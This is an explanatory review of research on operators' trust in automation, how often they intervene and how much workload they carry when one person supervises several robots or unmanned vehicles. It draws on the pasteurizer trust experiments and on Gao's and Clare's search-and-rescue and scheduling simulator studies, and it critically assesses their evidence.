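# Operator trust, intervention and workload when one person supervises several robots

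## What trust, intervention and workload mean in supervising several robots

Supervisory control means setting goals for automated machines, watching them work and stepping in when needed, rather than steering them continuously. Process plants have run this way for decades. It also lets one person, the operator, look after several mobile robots at once, provided the robots mostly run themselves. The operator must repeatedly decide whether to leave a robot alone. That decision depends partly on how much the operator trusts the automation, and each intervention takes time that another robot may have needed.

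*Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust* (Gao, Clare and colleagues, 2013) analyses a simulated search-and-rescue mission in which two operators shared the supervision of 24 robots inside a building. For 25 minutes, they watched the robots' camera pictures and marked each of 34 victims on a map when one came into view. A path-planning algorithm chose the robots' routes, but an operator could take over any single robot and drive it by hand (teleoperation). In interviews, many participants complained that robots returned to places they had explored and left other places unexplored.

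An operator who sees a robot enter the same corridor for the third time can leave it alone or drive it by hand. Leaving it alone takes no effort, but the robot may waste the rest of the mission. Driving it by hand gets it into an unexplored room, but the operator mostly stops watching the other robots' cameras while steering and may miss a victim who appears on one of them. Some systems also let the operator correct the plan instead of the robot. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, studied single operators working with an automated scheduler that assigns tasks to several vehicles. With such a scheduler, the operator can, for example, add a search task or replan, which means asking for a new schedule, checking it and accepting or rejecting it.

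An intervention is an action by the operator that changes what the robots would otherwise do, such as driving a robot, adding a task or replanning. Marking a victim on the map is not an intervention, because the robots carry on as before. The intervention rate is the number of interventions per unit of time. It is a crude measure because a single click and a five-minute drive through rubble each count once.

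The choice arises only because the operator controls the robots by goals. If the operator controlled each robot individually, every added robot would mean more work. An operator who needed 30 seconds to set a route would take 12 minutes to set routes for 24 robots, almost half of the mission, and the first robot would probably have finished its route long before the last one received any. Gao and colleagues note that in 2013 real rescue teams usually needed two people to drive one robot. Under goal-based control, the operator says what the team should achieve, and a planning algorithm decides which robot goes where until the operator intervenes. This saves a great deal of work but exposes the mission to the planner's weaknesses. Clare calls automated schedulers "brittle" because they use only the variables, objectives and constraints that their designers judged critical. An operator may well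 notice something the designers left out, but may also be wrong about it.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Both conditions hold in the search mission because the operator does not know where the victims are and will miss some if the planner searches badly.

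This definition calls trust an attitude, whereas other researchers have used the word for a belief, a willingness to take a risk or the risky act itself. Lee and See separate these with a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator who has watched a robot revisit a corridor may believe that the planner repeats itself (a belief), lose some trust in it (an attitude), decide to drive that robot by hand (an intention) and then do so (behaviour). Reliance, which means leaving the task to the automation, is a behaviour, and many things can keep trust from leading to it. In Lee and See's example, operators trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

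With many robots, the opposite case is probably more common, where the operator distrusts the planner but relies on it anyway because they are busy elsewhere. In the search mission, each of the two operators could drive only one robot at a time, so the planner always controlled at least 22 of the 24, whether or not the operators trusted it. A researcher who measured trust by the share of robots left to the planner would get a figure above 90 per cent for every team, including teams that thought the planner was useless.

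Reliability is a property of the automation, how consistently it does its task without faults, and it can change without the operator noticing. Operators learn about it from the automation's record, which Lee and See class as the "performance" basis of trust. Their other two bases are "process", whether the automation's methods suit the situation, and "purpose", whether people are using it for what its designers intended. An operator might trust a route planner because it has found victims all morning, because the operator understands how it divides up the floor, or because its makers built it for collapsed buildings. Trust based on only one of these can be volatile.

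Trust calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the automation's capability, and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", falls short of it. Lee and See also distinguish the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how strongly trust responds to differences in capability. It is low if a planner goes from excellent to poor and the operator's trust hardly changes. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions and moments. An operator with high specificity might trust the planner in open halls but not in narrow corridors, or trust it less once dust has covered the cameras.

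Calibration is easier to define than to measure, because researchers usually measure trust with a rating and capability in other units, such as victims found per hour, and there is no standard for which rating should match which rate. To show that an operator overtrusts a planner, a researcher needs at least some independent evidence of how well the planner performs when nobody intervenes.

Separate terms describe the behaviour that can follow from poor calibration. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley define use as voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it, which they trace most often to false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without regard to how this affects the people who work with it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system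 malfunctioned and whose crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

Misuse often comes from overtrust and disuse from undertrust, but both are errors of behaviour and can have other causes. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) identifies two that need no misplaced trust. Operators may not recognise that they have both an automatic and a manual option, or they may misjudge what each option is worth. A trusting temperament does not reliably produce misuse either. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant,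 while those who scored low detected 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using, but say that this needs further study.

### The pasteurizer experiments

Thomas Sheridan proposed in the 1970s, before multi-robot systems, that trust governs the choice between automatic and manual control. The experiments that supported this idea came from process control, chiefly from work by Bonnie Muir, John Lee and Neville Moray with a simulated pasteurization plant.

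*Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) describes a later version of the plant. Juice flows through a heating system, and the operator sets the feedstock pump rate, the steam pump rate and the heater. The aim is to produce as much as possible without burning the juice or having to recycle it. The simulation uses heat-transfer equations, and its time lags and feedback loops make it awkward to run by hand, as a real plant would be. The operator can switch between automatic and manual control at any time. The experimenter can introduce faults in the automatic control, the manual control or both, and record what the operator does and how much trust the operator reports.

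John Lee (1992) ran four experiments of this kind for his doctorate under Moray, reported in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. Lee and Moray also published on the subject in 1992 and 1994. In the first experiment, some faults were transient and others continuous, and both kinds affected trust over several trials. Trust declined gradually when a fault appeared and recovered gradually when it went away, a pattern researchers call trust inertia. A time-series analysis showed that trust depended on current and recent faults, current and recent performance, and recent trust.

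*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments with a milk pasteurizer. Operators based their trust ratings mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even when the plant's overall performance did not suffer. They used the automation they trusted and preferred manual control where they did not trust it. They also watched the automation less the more they trusted it. Operators in Lee's fourth experiment likewise monitored untrusted controllers more often, so distrust takes up attention even before an operator intervenes.

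In Muir and Moray's plant, distrust of one function of a component reduced trust in another function of the same component, but not in an independent component of the same system.

In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt the milk plant and repeated the tasks with 12 male students, then used them again in a further study with engineering students. Her results confirmed that trust grows as people work with a machine, and that trust lost to a fault can return after a period without errors. But faults had relatively small effects on trust in her process-control tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that any sign of incompetence lowers it. Muir and Moray had also reported that trust starts from faith in the machine and comes to rest on dependability and then predictability, whereas in Lee's data dependability was consistently the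 best predictor. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, another replication with undergraduates, also found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. These studies are small, and students who have grown up with computers may approach automation differently from the participants of the 1990s. Still, the findings on the stages of trust and its sensitivity to minor faults look less secure than the finding that it recovers slowly.

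### Trust relative to self-confidence

Trust alone did not account for who took manual control. In his second and third experiments John Lee also asked operators how confident they were in their own ability to run the plant by hand. The choice between automatic and manual control followed the two attitudes together. Gao and Lee write the relation as a subtraction:

P = T − SC

Here T is trust in the automation, SC is self-confidence in manual control, and P is the operator's preference for automatic control. The operator leaves the automation on when P is clearly positive and takes over when it is clearly negative. Two operators who trust a planner equally can therefore behave in opposite ways. If trust and self-confidence are rated from 0 to 1, an operator with trust of 0.5 and self-confidence of 0.9, perhaps someone who has driven robots for years, has a P of −0.4 and takes over. A novice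 with the same trust but self-confidence of 0.2 has a P of +0.3 and leaves the automation on. An observer who saw only their behaviour would probably conclude, mistakenly, that the novice trusts the planner more.

Small differences did not make people switch between automatic and manual control. Gao and Lee used data from 24 people who ran the juice plant in four-minute trials while faults in either the automatic or the manual control grew larger. More people moved to manual control as the automation's faults grew. Within a single trial, however, participants tended to use automatic control either all of the time or not at all. Gao and Lee reproduce this pattern with a threshold that P must cross before the operator switches.

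Lee's statistical model, which combined trust, self-confidence and each person's standing bias, accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the plant's three automatic controllers. That is a good fit, but not all of it can be attributed to trust. The time-series account of these data also includes the operator's previous use of the controllers, and people who used automatic control a moment ago are likely to be using it still, for reasons that may have nothing to do with trust. The correlations in all of these experiments are also hard to interpret, because a fault both lowers the operator's trust and gives the operator a good reason to take over. Trust and reliance would therefore fall together even if trust had no effect on reliance. To separate the effect of trust from that of the fault, an experimenter has to change trust while leaving the automation as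 it was.

### From one plant to several robots

A robot team differs from a pasteurizer in ways that affect nearly all of these findings, most obviously in the demands on the operator's attention. Bainbridge (1983) observed that automation leaves the operator to monitor the system and, when it goes wrong, either take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires manual skill to stabilise the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. With one plant, the operator who takes over is still looking at the plant, but with several robots the operator must also decide which of them needs attention, and loses sight of some while helping another. Crandall et al. (2011) tried computing this allocation from a model of the human-robot team. They concluded that operators should treat such predictions as guidance rather than orders, since small changes in an unpredictable environment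 can make the model much less accurate.

The comparison between trust and self-confidence also changes with several robots. In the pasteurizer, P compares the automation's control of a process with the operator's control of the same process. In a robot team, the operator might be sure of driving one robot better than the planner does and still do better to leave it alone, because the other robots may do worse while the operator is driving. An operator who weighs only trust and self-confidence for the robot on the screen will tend to intervene too often. How often operators make this mistake has to be measured in real or simulated teams, since it can't be derived from P alone.

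Gao and Lee distinguish automation whose capability the operator can observe at all times from automation whose capability is visible only while it is switched on. Robots under a planner seem to belong to the first kind, because most of them keep running while the operator drives one. But the operator is not watching the others during that time and misses the information about them on the screen, so trust may lag further behind the robots' actual capability than it did in the plant.

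It is also unclear whether the operator's trust should attach to each robot or to the planner they share. Muir and Moray found that distrust of one component did not spread to components independent of it. A broken wheel on one of 24 robots is likewise no evidence about the other 23. But the same algorithm plans routes for all of them, so one robot's pointless loop is fair evidence about the rest. The operator has to tell a robot's fault from the planner's, often from a few seconds of video. Lee and See call this kind of distinction in trust functional specificity, and it is harder to achieve here than with a single plant.

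Finally, the pace differs. In many industrial processes, a control action takes minutes or hours to have most of its effect, according to the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983). A search mission may be over in 25 minutes. If the operator's trust takes a good part of that time to adjust to the evidence, the operator may spend much of the mission acting on an early impression.

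### How researchers measure workload

Workload is the demand the work places on the operator. It limits how many robots one person can supervise effectively, a number known as fan-out. Researchers have no agreed unit for workload. They measure it by ratings, busy time or spare capacity, which can give conflicting results for the same person on the same mission.

The usual rating scale for workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a trial, the operator scores mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), effort, frustration and their own performance. In the search mission, Gao and colleagues compared three groups of trials that differed in how often operators drove robots by hand. Operators reported much higher temporal demand when they drove by hand more often (F(2,134) = 68.37, p < 0.001). Neither overall workload nor any of the other five scores differed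 significantly between the groups, so comparing only overall scores would not have shown the difference in time pressure.

Another weakness of these ratings is that the operator gives them only once, at the end. Two frantic minutes in an otherwise quiet mission may barely affect the score or may largely determine it, and the researcher cannot tell which from the score alone. Comparisons between people are also uncertain, because two operators may rate the same workload differently, one at 70 and the other at 50.

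Utilization is the share of mission time during which the operator is busy with a task. Researchers can compute it from the computer's log of the operator's actions, so it doesn't depend on the operator's memory or opinion. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which performance can begin to suffer above about 70 per cent utilization. However, the measure treats every task as equally demanding. For example, in a 25-minute mission, one operator might drive robots by hand for ten minutes and spend four more marking victims, while another spends 14 minutes approving routine requests. Both would have a utilization of 56 per cent, though steering a robot through rubble is presumably much more demanding than approving requests.

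Utilization also leaves out passive monitoring. That may be a tolerable simplification for many jobs, but in the search mission, watching the cameras is the operator's main duty. A person who spent the remaining 11 minutes scanning a dozen camera feeds for victims would count as idle the whole time. The omission is a bigger problem for a study of trust because, according to the pasteurizer results, operators who distrust automation watch it more. Utilization therefore misses part of the work that distrust creates.

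Spare capacity is harder to measure, and researchers usually estimate it with a secondary task. While supervising the robots, the operator also responds as quickly as possible to an occasional signal, such as a light or a text message. A slow response suggests that supervision is using most of the operator's capacity. The method can detect mental work that the log doesn't record, including monitoring. But the extra task adds some load of its own, and it samples workload only when a signal appears. A slow response also doesn't always mean the operator was overloaded, because they may have been looking at another part of the screen or may have reasonably decided that a victim mattered more than the signal.

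Reported time pressure, logged busy time and response time to signals don't show whether the operator is supervising well. An operator who overtrusts the planner and has stopped checking the cameras may have a low workload on all three measures, and so appear able to take on more robots, even when the robots already assigned are going round the same corridor repeatedly.

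## What records of operators' behaviour in simulators show

Simulators can log every action an operator takes, so researchers can reanalyse old experiments for patterns they were not designed to test. Gao, Clare and their colleagues did this with a search-and-rescue study and a reconnaissance study, and concluded from both that operators intervene more when they trust the automation less. Nobody had tried to raise or lower trust in either study. The researchers grouped finished missions and compared operators' behaviour across the groups. This method describes behaviour in detail over missions of 20 minutes or more, but provides much weaker evidence of its causes.

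### Driving robots by hand in the search mission

The search mission with 24 robots began as a study of teamwork. Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli, in *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots* (2012), recruited 48 people aged 19 to 47, most of them students, and put them in pairs. Half of the pairs shared control of all 24 robots, and in the other half each operator controlled 12. Each pair trained for 15 minutes and then had three trials in the same building, with the victims in different places each time.

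The experimenters also varied the alert across each pair's three trials. One trial had no alert. In another, the system displayed a message and beeped to suggest moving on when an operator had spent more than 30 seconds on one robot. In the remaining trial, the system gave the same warning and then switched the operator to another robot five seconds later. The order of conditions varied between pairs.

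*Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey, 2014) describes a path planner that chose the path predicted to add the most information to the robots' joint map of the building. A path could double back through places already on the map, although the planner gave no extra credit for repeat visits. Each robot shared its planned path with only some of the robots nearby. The participants who complained afterwards that robots kept returning to the same places were therefore probably describing the planner's actual behaviour. Many also said in the interviews that the planner could not be trusted, and that the search was not thorough if they relied on it alone.

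Operators drove robots by hand both to send them into unexplored rooms and to mark victims. An operator who spotted a victim selected the robot, often had to steer it until the victim was back in view, and then double-clicked on the map. The mark counted only if it lay within one metre of the victim's true position. The logs recorded both kinds of driving as teleoperation.

According to Gao and colleagues, operators spent an average of 1,055 seconds of a 25-minute trial (70 per cent) driving robots when the pair shared them, and 1,167 seconds (78 per cent) when each operator had 12. These figures may include some time spent only looking at the picture, since a spell of driving seems to have been counted as lasting until the operator marked a victim or selected another robot. Even so, these operators spent most of the mission attending to one robot at a time, and had only the remaining time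 for the others.

In their 2013 reanalysis, Gao and colleagues found that operators drove for longer in later trials than in earlier ones (F(2,141) = 7.37, p < 0.001). The alerts can't easily explain this rise, because their order was balanced across the pairs. Gao and colleagues concluded from the rise and the interview complaints that operators had lost trust in the planner over the three trials and so intervened more.

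The analysts then looked at how often operators drove, rather than for how long. They counted each operator's driving "actions" per minute in each trial, smoothed the counts over five-minute windows, and grouped similar records by hierarchical clustering. The 144 operator trials (48 people with three trials each) fell into six clusters. The analysts dropped three clusters that held only seven trials in total. The other three had a low, medium and high frequency of manual driving.

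Operators in the low group found significantly fewer victims than those in the other two groups (F(2,134) = 16.67, p < 0.001). The high group did no better than the medium group, and the groups' workload ratings differed only on time pressure. Gao and colleagues interpreted this as diminishing returns, where some driving helps the search but more than a moderate amount only makes the operator feel more hurried.

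The clusters are weaker evidence for that reading than they seem. Marking a victim often required driving, so an operator who found more victims would have driven more often for that reason alone. Part of the difference between the low group and the others may therefore be an effect of finding victims rather than a cause of it.

The benefit is also hard to find in pairs' results. In the original analysis, Gao and colleagues found no correlation between the partners' combined driving time and the number of victims the pair found. An operator's own driving time did correlate with the number of victims that operator marked, but weakly (r = 0.189, p = 0.023). One possible explanation is that partners who shared the robots were competing for the same victims. If the busier partner marks a victim, the other has one fewer to find, so how they divide the victims doesn't change the pair's total. Consistent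 with this, partners' individual scores differed more in pairs that shared the robots than in pairs that split them.

Manual driving probably had some use, however. Pairs that drove for longer explored more of the building (r = 0.431, p < 0.001), and pairs that explored more found more victims (r = 0.470, p < 0.001). These correlations use total driving time, whereas the clusters use frequency, and an operator can score high on one and low on the other.

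The alerts particularly affected how often operators drove. Without an alert, operators drove less often and for longer at a time. They averaged about 42 spells of 29 seconds per trial when the system suggested moving on, and about 50 spells of 22 seconds when it forced a switch. Yet the alerts had no significant effect on the number of victims found. Gao and colleagues clustered the trials from all three conditions together in 2013, so the high group may contain many trials in which the system kept taking the robot away from the operator. Some operators then probably selected the same robot again, which could produce frequent driving without helping them find more victims, whatever they thought of the planner.

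A beep after 30 seconds on a robot is likely to make people feel rushed, so it might also account for some of the time pressure. Comparing operators within a single alert condition would remove this problem. The original analysis, which used total driving time, found no relation with overall workload either (r = −0.004), but did find one with mental demand (r = 0.372, p = 0.001). Driving often and driving for a long time seem to burden operators in different ways.

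### Guiding a scheduler for four vehicles

In the reconnaissance study, each operator worked alone in a simulator called OPS-USERS, supervising four unmanned vehicles: a fixed-wing aircraft, a rotary-wing aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. Clare, Cummings and colleagues reported the experiment in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012), and Clare reanalysed its data in his 2013 thesis. The vehicles search an area for moving targets, track the ones they find and destroy hostile ones. The operator has to identify each target as hostile, friendly or unknown, give it a priority and approve every weapon launch. The operator also receives chat messages with questions and, every five minutes, changes to the mission's goals.

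The operator can't steer any of the vehicles. An automated scheduler proposes a schedule, the operator approves it, and the vehicles receive a list of tasks in order of priority and settle among themselves which vehicle does what. They search with a local algorithm, which can neglect remote parts of the map. The operator can intervene in four ways:

- Create a search task, which tells the vehicles to search a particular place.
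- Replan. A button flashes when the scheduler has found a schedule that it scores at least 5 per cent better than the current one, but the operator can press it at any time.
- Change the objective function, the formula by which the scheduler scores schedules, so that it fits the current goals of the mission.
- Try a "what-if" assignment, which forces one task into the schedule if possible and shows what happens to the other tasks as a result.

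Thirty people each completed two 20-minute missions with ten hidden targets. Their utilization fell from about 60 per cent at the start of a mission to about 30 per cent at the end. Nearly all of this fall was in work the mission required, such as identifying targets and answering messages. In Clare's figures, required work took 39 per cent of the operator's time in the first two minutes and 10 per cent in the last two, which leaves roughly 20 per cent for interventions at both ends. Operators therefore spent a fairly steady share of their time guiding the scheduler, even when they had far more time to spare.

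Clare then used a clustering algorithm to divide the 60 missions into three groups by the share of the area that the vehicles had covered by the end. He compared the 11 missions with high coverage to the 26 with low coverage and left out the middle group.

| Measure | 11 best missions compared with 26 worst | p |
|---|---|---|
| Area covered | More | < 0.001 |
| Search tasks created | More | < 0.001 |
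| Replanning | More frequent | 0.003 |
| Time per replan | Shorter | 0.022 |
| What-if assignments | No significant difference | 0.062 |
| Changes to the objective function | No significant difference | 0.759 |
| Utilization | No significant difference | 0.125 |
| Targets found | No significant difference | 0.587 |

Clare used area covered to form the groups, so they were bound to differ on it. The differences in what operators did are more informative. With five kinds of operator action to compare, one might differ by chance, and a simple correction lowers the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.01. The results for search tasks and replanning meet the lower threshold, but the result for time per replan does not.

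These two actions could have increased coverage. A search task can send a vehicle to a remote part of the map that the local algorithm would have left unsearched, and the vehicles take on the task only after the operator replans. Clare's result is therefore at least compatible with a direct benefit from intervening.

It is also fairly clear why the more active operators weren't measurably busier: their extra interventions took little time. Clare puts the time needed to create a search task at 2.8 seconds, and for a replan he uses 4.5 seconds in the best group and 7.7 seconds in the worst. Two additional search tasks and one additional replan in a two-minute period would take an operator in the best group about ten seconds, or 8 per cent of the time, and that operator would save some of it by checking schedules faster. In the search mission, a single spell of driving typically took more than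 20 seconds, so the same intervention rate implies very different workloads in the two simulators.

The results depended heavily on using area as the measure of success. Clare also grouped the missions by the number of targets found, with 14 missions in the best group and 13 in the worst, and none of the five operator actions differed significantly between the groups. Utilization did differ (p = 0.026), but each target found creates an identification task, so finding targets may have caused the difference. He concentrated on area because operators' behaviour differed when missions were grouped by it, and also because it is a continuous measure, operators could see it on the map, and earlier work had shown that people could improve it.

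These reasons are sensible, and with only ten targets in a mission, luck may strongly affect how many an operator finds. But the vehicles were covering the area in order to find targets, and the operators who covered the most area found no more targets than the others. The study supports the claim that intervening improved coverage, but not that it made the mission more successful overall.

After each mission, the operators rated their satisfaction with the scheduler's plans from 1 to 5, and nobody gave a 5. Satisfaction was lower in the 11 best missions than in the 26 worst (p = 0.007). Across all missions, less satisfied operators tended to create more search tasks (correlation −0.394, p = 0.002), although a correlation of this size would account for only about 16 per cent of the variance. When Clare compared area covered across all levels of satisfaction, instead of between the best and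 worst missions, the difference was marginally significant (p = 0.064).

Clare used satisfaction as a stand-in for trust, reasoning that trust, as Lee and See define it, depends on whether the automation serves the operator's goals. He concluded that the better performers trusted the scheduler less. They may well have been right, since earlier work had shown that a central search algorithm or a person could improve on the vehicles' own search.

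The table shows that operators in the best missions spent less time evaluating each schedule, which doesn't fit this conclusion well. In the pasteurizer experiments, distrust led operators to monitor the automation more closely, so operators who distrust a scheduler might be expected to examine its proposals for longer. Clare regards the quick decisions as a sign that these operators were using the system as its designers intended. They may also have trusted the scheduler to assign tasks but not to decide where to search, a difference that a single satisfaction rating can't show.

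### Whether distrust explains the interventions

Neither study measured trust during a mission. Participants in the search mission gave their opinion of the planner in interviews after the experiment, so the interviews can't show whether trust fell between the first trial and the third. Participants may have thought poorly of the planner from the start and driven more later because they had become better at driving.

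Practice is a serious rival explanation, because the building was the same in all three trials. By the third, operators had spent almost an hour learning the rooms and the controls. In their original analysis, Gao and colleagues reported that the number of victims found depended significantly on trial order. They attributed this to learning, so they left the first trial out of part of their analysis. Gao and Lee's relation P = T − SC shows how practice alone could increase the amount of driving. Suppose an operator's trust in the planner (T) stays at 0.6 while self-confidence in driving (SC) rises from 0.4 to 0.8. P then falls from +0.2 to −0.2, and the operator starts to prefer manual control without having lost any trust.

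Familiarity with the building would also help an operator see which rooms the robots were missing and how to reach them. Using a new building for each trial would have helped to separate these explanations, as would asking operators to rate their trust after every trial. If operators drove the robots more from trial to trial while their trust ratings stayed level, practice would be the better explanation.

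Operators who each had 12 robots drove for almost two minutes longer per trial than operators who shared 24 in pairs, although everyone used the same planner. Gao and colleagues suggest that operators with their own robots had more time to drive because they had less need to coordinate. Pairs who shared robots talked for an average of 178 seconds per trial, against 53 seconds for the others. The amount of driving can therefore change considerably for reasons that have little to do with the planner's quality, though this does not rule out an effect of trust.

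In the reconnaissance study, operators rated their satisfaction after they had finished intervening, so the interventions themselves could have lowered it. The scheduler often had too few vehicles to assign every task, and operators who created many search tasks presumably saw more of them left unassigned. One participant complained that tasks went unassigned while some vehicles seemed to be idle. The negative correlation between satisfaction and the number of search tasks could therefore appear even if all operators started with the same trust in the scheduler and trust did not affect how many tasks they created.

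Skill could also explain why operators who were less satisfied with the scheduler got better results. A person who is quick with the interface can check schedules faster, create more search tasks and cover more area, and may also notice the scheduler's mistakes sooner and so be less satisfied with it. The better result would then come from the person's skill rather than their dissatisfaction.

Clare proposes that the best performers reached an appropriate level of trust earlier in the mission. This goes beyond the correlation, because a rating at the end can't show when an operator's opinion changed. He treats the idea as a hypothesis, which he then tested in an experiment where he tried to change 48 people's trust directly.

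The statistical tests also treat repeated missions by the same person as if they came from different people. The test of driving time across trials uses 141 error degrees of freedom, which would be right for 144 independent trials in three groups, but only 48 people took part. A test that followed each person through the three trials would have 94, and it might well detect the rise more clearly because it would set aside stable differences between people. The problem is worse for the clusters. Someone who drives very little in all three trials can supply three of the trials in the low group, and the p-value will then exaggerate how widely the pattern holds. The 11 best reconnaissance missions could likewise have come from as few as six people, since everyone completed two.

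The search mission is also harder to interpret because its operators worked in pairs. Partners sat in the same room and could talk freely, so one partner's complaints about the planner may have influenced the other's opinion and behaviour. They could also divide the work. Gao and colleagues observed that some pairs that shared the robots agreed in advance who would control which ones. An operator in the low group may have trusted the planner, or may have left most of the driving to a partner who was better at it.

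## Experiments that tried to change operators' trust

Clare tried to change how much 48 people trusted the automated scheduler in OPS-USERS, the simulator from his reconnaissance study. Before their missions, some participants read other users' praise of the scheduler and others read complaints, but the scheduler worked the same way for everyone. Praise raised people's reported trust but had no measurable effect on how much of the area their vehicles covered. The study's main result, a 10 per cent gain in performance from lower trust, comes from a later comparison of 11 people who often played video games.

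### How the experiment worked

The participants were students and researchers at MIT, aged 18 to 32. After a slide tutorial, a 15-minute practice session and a short test, each completed two missions like those in the reconnaissance study. For the first ten minutes, operators received messages telling them to focus mainly on searching and not to destroy any targets.

Clare varied three things:

- Comments about the scheduler. After the tutorial, 16 people read praise from earlier users, 16 read complaints and 16 read nothing.
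- A reference line. A plot showed the area covered so far beside a red line, which the training described as the average of previous users. Half of the participants saw a low line that ended at 53.2 per cent, and half saw a high one that ended at 76.6 per cent. The lines actually came from the worst and best groups of missions in the reconnaissance study.
- A delay. In one of each person's two missions, the plot showed coverage 120 seconds late.

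The experiment had a 3 × 2 × 2 design, with three kinds of comment, two lines, and a plot with or without the delay. Eight people had each combination of comments and line. Because the comments were randomly assigned, any reliable difference between the comment groups in what people did afterwards would be evidence that the comments caused it. The reconnaissance study could not provide evidence of cause.

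Every two minutes, operators used a small window to rate three things from 1 to 7: their trust in the scheduler, how well the system was performing, and how well they expected it to be performing. The perceived performance gap is the difference between the last two ratings, as a share of expected performance. Operators also rated their trust after the practice session and answered 12 questions about it at the end.

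The two passages of comments differed in content as well as tone. The praise was mostly about speed and ease of use, and one user had called the system "intuitive to work with". The complaints described particular failings, such as tasks left waiting while vehicles seemed idle, and one user had written, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Readers could learn from the complaints where the scheduler needed help. So if they had intervened more, it might have been because of that information, whether or not their trust had changed.

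### What Clare predicted

Clare used a computational model of the operator to predict the result of each change before running the experiment. In the model, the scheduler is good but not optimal, so an operator who trusts it less intervenes more and covers more of the area, until the operator is overloaded.

| Condition | Predicted area covered | Observed area covered | p for the observed difference |
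|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 68.6% | 62.9% | 0.984 (all three groups) |
| No comments | 62.7% | 63.7% | |
| Praise | 60.3% | 62.4% | |
| High line | 67.5% | 63.2% | 0.961 |
| Low line | 62.7% | 62.8% | |
| Delayed plot | 63.1% | 65.1% | 0.486 |
| Immediate plot | 66.1% | 60.8% | |

The predictions for the comments depended on a guess about how much reading them would change readers' trust. The people who wrote the complaints had been 23 per cent less satisfied with the scheduler than the average user, and those who wrote the praise had been 12 per cent more satisfied. Clare assumed that readers' initial trust would shift by the same percentages.

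The results gave more support to his assumption that operators could improve on the scheduler. The vehicles covered 56.2 per cent of the area in a baseline mission without human guidance, and an average of 63.0 per cent when participants guided them. This difference is the human value added, the gain or loss in team performance due to the operator's interventions. Coverage exceeded the baseline in 80 of the 96 missions and fell below it in the other 16. The best mission reached 85.0 per cent. A more active operator could therefore have improved coverage, but might also have reduced it.

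### Reported trust rose but behaviour did not follow

Praise raised trust ratings. After the practice session, people who had read praise rated their trust at 6.19 on average, against 5.44 for people who had read nothing (p = 0.010) and 5.13 for people who had read complaints (p = 0.002). During the missions the averages were lower but in the same order, at 5.54, 4.82 and 4.46. People who had read complaints did not report significantly lower trust than people who had read nothing, either after practice (p = 0.420) or during the missions (p = 0.300). Clare suggests that people will raise their trust because of what others say but need to work with the automation themselves before they lower it. He acknowledges that the choice of quotations could also explain the difference.

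The three groups covered almost the same area (F(2,41) = 0.016, p = 0.984). They also found similar numbers of targets, spent similar amounts of time on each new schedule and had similar utilization. People who had read complaints clicked the mouse 359 times per mission, compared with 318 for those who had read praise, but the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.130).

People who read complaints covered 0.5 percentage points more than people who read praise, whereas the model had predicted a difference of 8.3 points. If each person counts as one observation, the published means and standard deviations give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −6 to +7 points. With only 16 people in a group, the experiment could have missed a benefit or a loss of three or four points, but it is much less likely to have missed an effect as large as the model predicted.

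One possible reason the trust ratings changed but behaviour didn't is that the comments affected the ratings more than participants' actual trust. A participant who has just read a page of compliments can guess which answer the experimenter wants. The change in ratings was also modest, about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale between praise and no comments. In the pasteurizer experiments, small differences between trust and self-confidence didn't make people switch to manual control, and a similar threshold may have applied here.

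The mission probably also limited the effect. Operators received messages instructing them to search particular quadrants of the map, so even an operator who trusted the scheduler completely would still have created those search tasks. A $100 prize for the best performer gave everyone a further reason to try hard. Workload may have mattered too. One participant wrote, "If there was a lot happening it was easier to just trust", though Clare doubts that this is really trust.

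After both missions, the groups did not differ significantly on the 12-question survey (p = 0.371). Clare concludes that the effect of the comments had worn off, which may be right, but the evidence is weak. The groups were still in the same order, with average scores of 15.3 after praise, 14.1 after no comments and 9.3 after complaints, on a scale from −28 to 44. Scores varied so much within each group that the test could easily have missed a real difference of several points. The earlier effect had also been measured differently, with a single rating.

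### Mistakes after reading complaints

The comments did affect one serious kind of error, destroying a target that was friendly or that the rules did not yet allow operators to destroy. Operators who had read complaints made this error in 11 of their 32 missions, compared with 3 of the other 64. As few as six people could have been responsible for all 11, and the p-value of 0.001 does not take this into account.

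Clare suggests that the operators may have been frustrated with the scheduler and ignored the rules, or may have expected to do badly and so performed badly. He thinks it more likely that they had less spare capacity and missed or misread a message. In support of this, people who had read complaints were slower to respond to two of the five secondary tasks, which were messages requiring a reply or a new search task. In the fifth minute, they took 19.8 seconds to answer a question, compared with 12.3 seconds for people who had read praise. In the eleventh minute, the times were 26.9 and 18.4 seconds.

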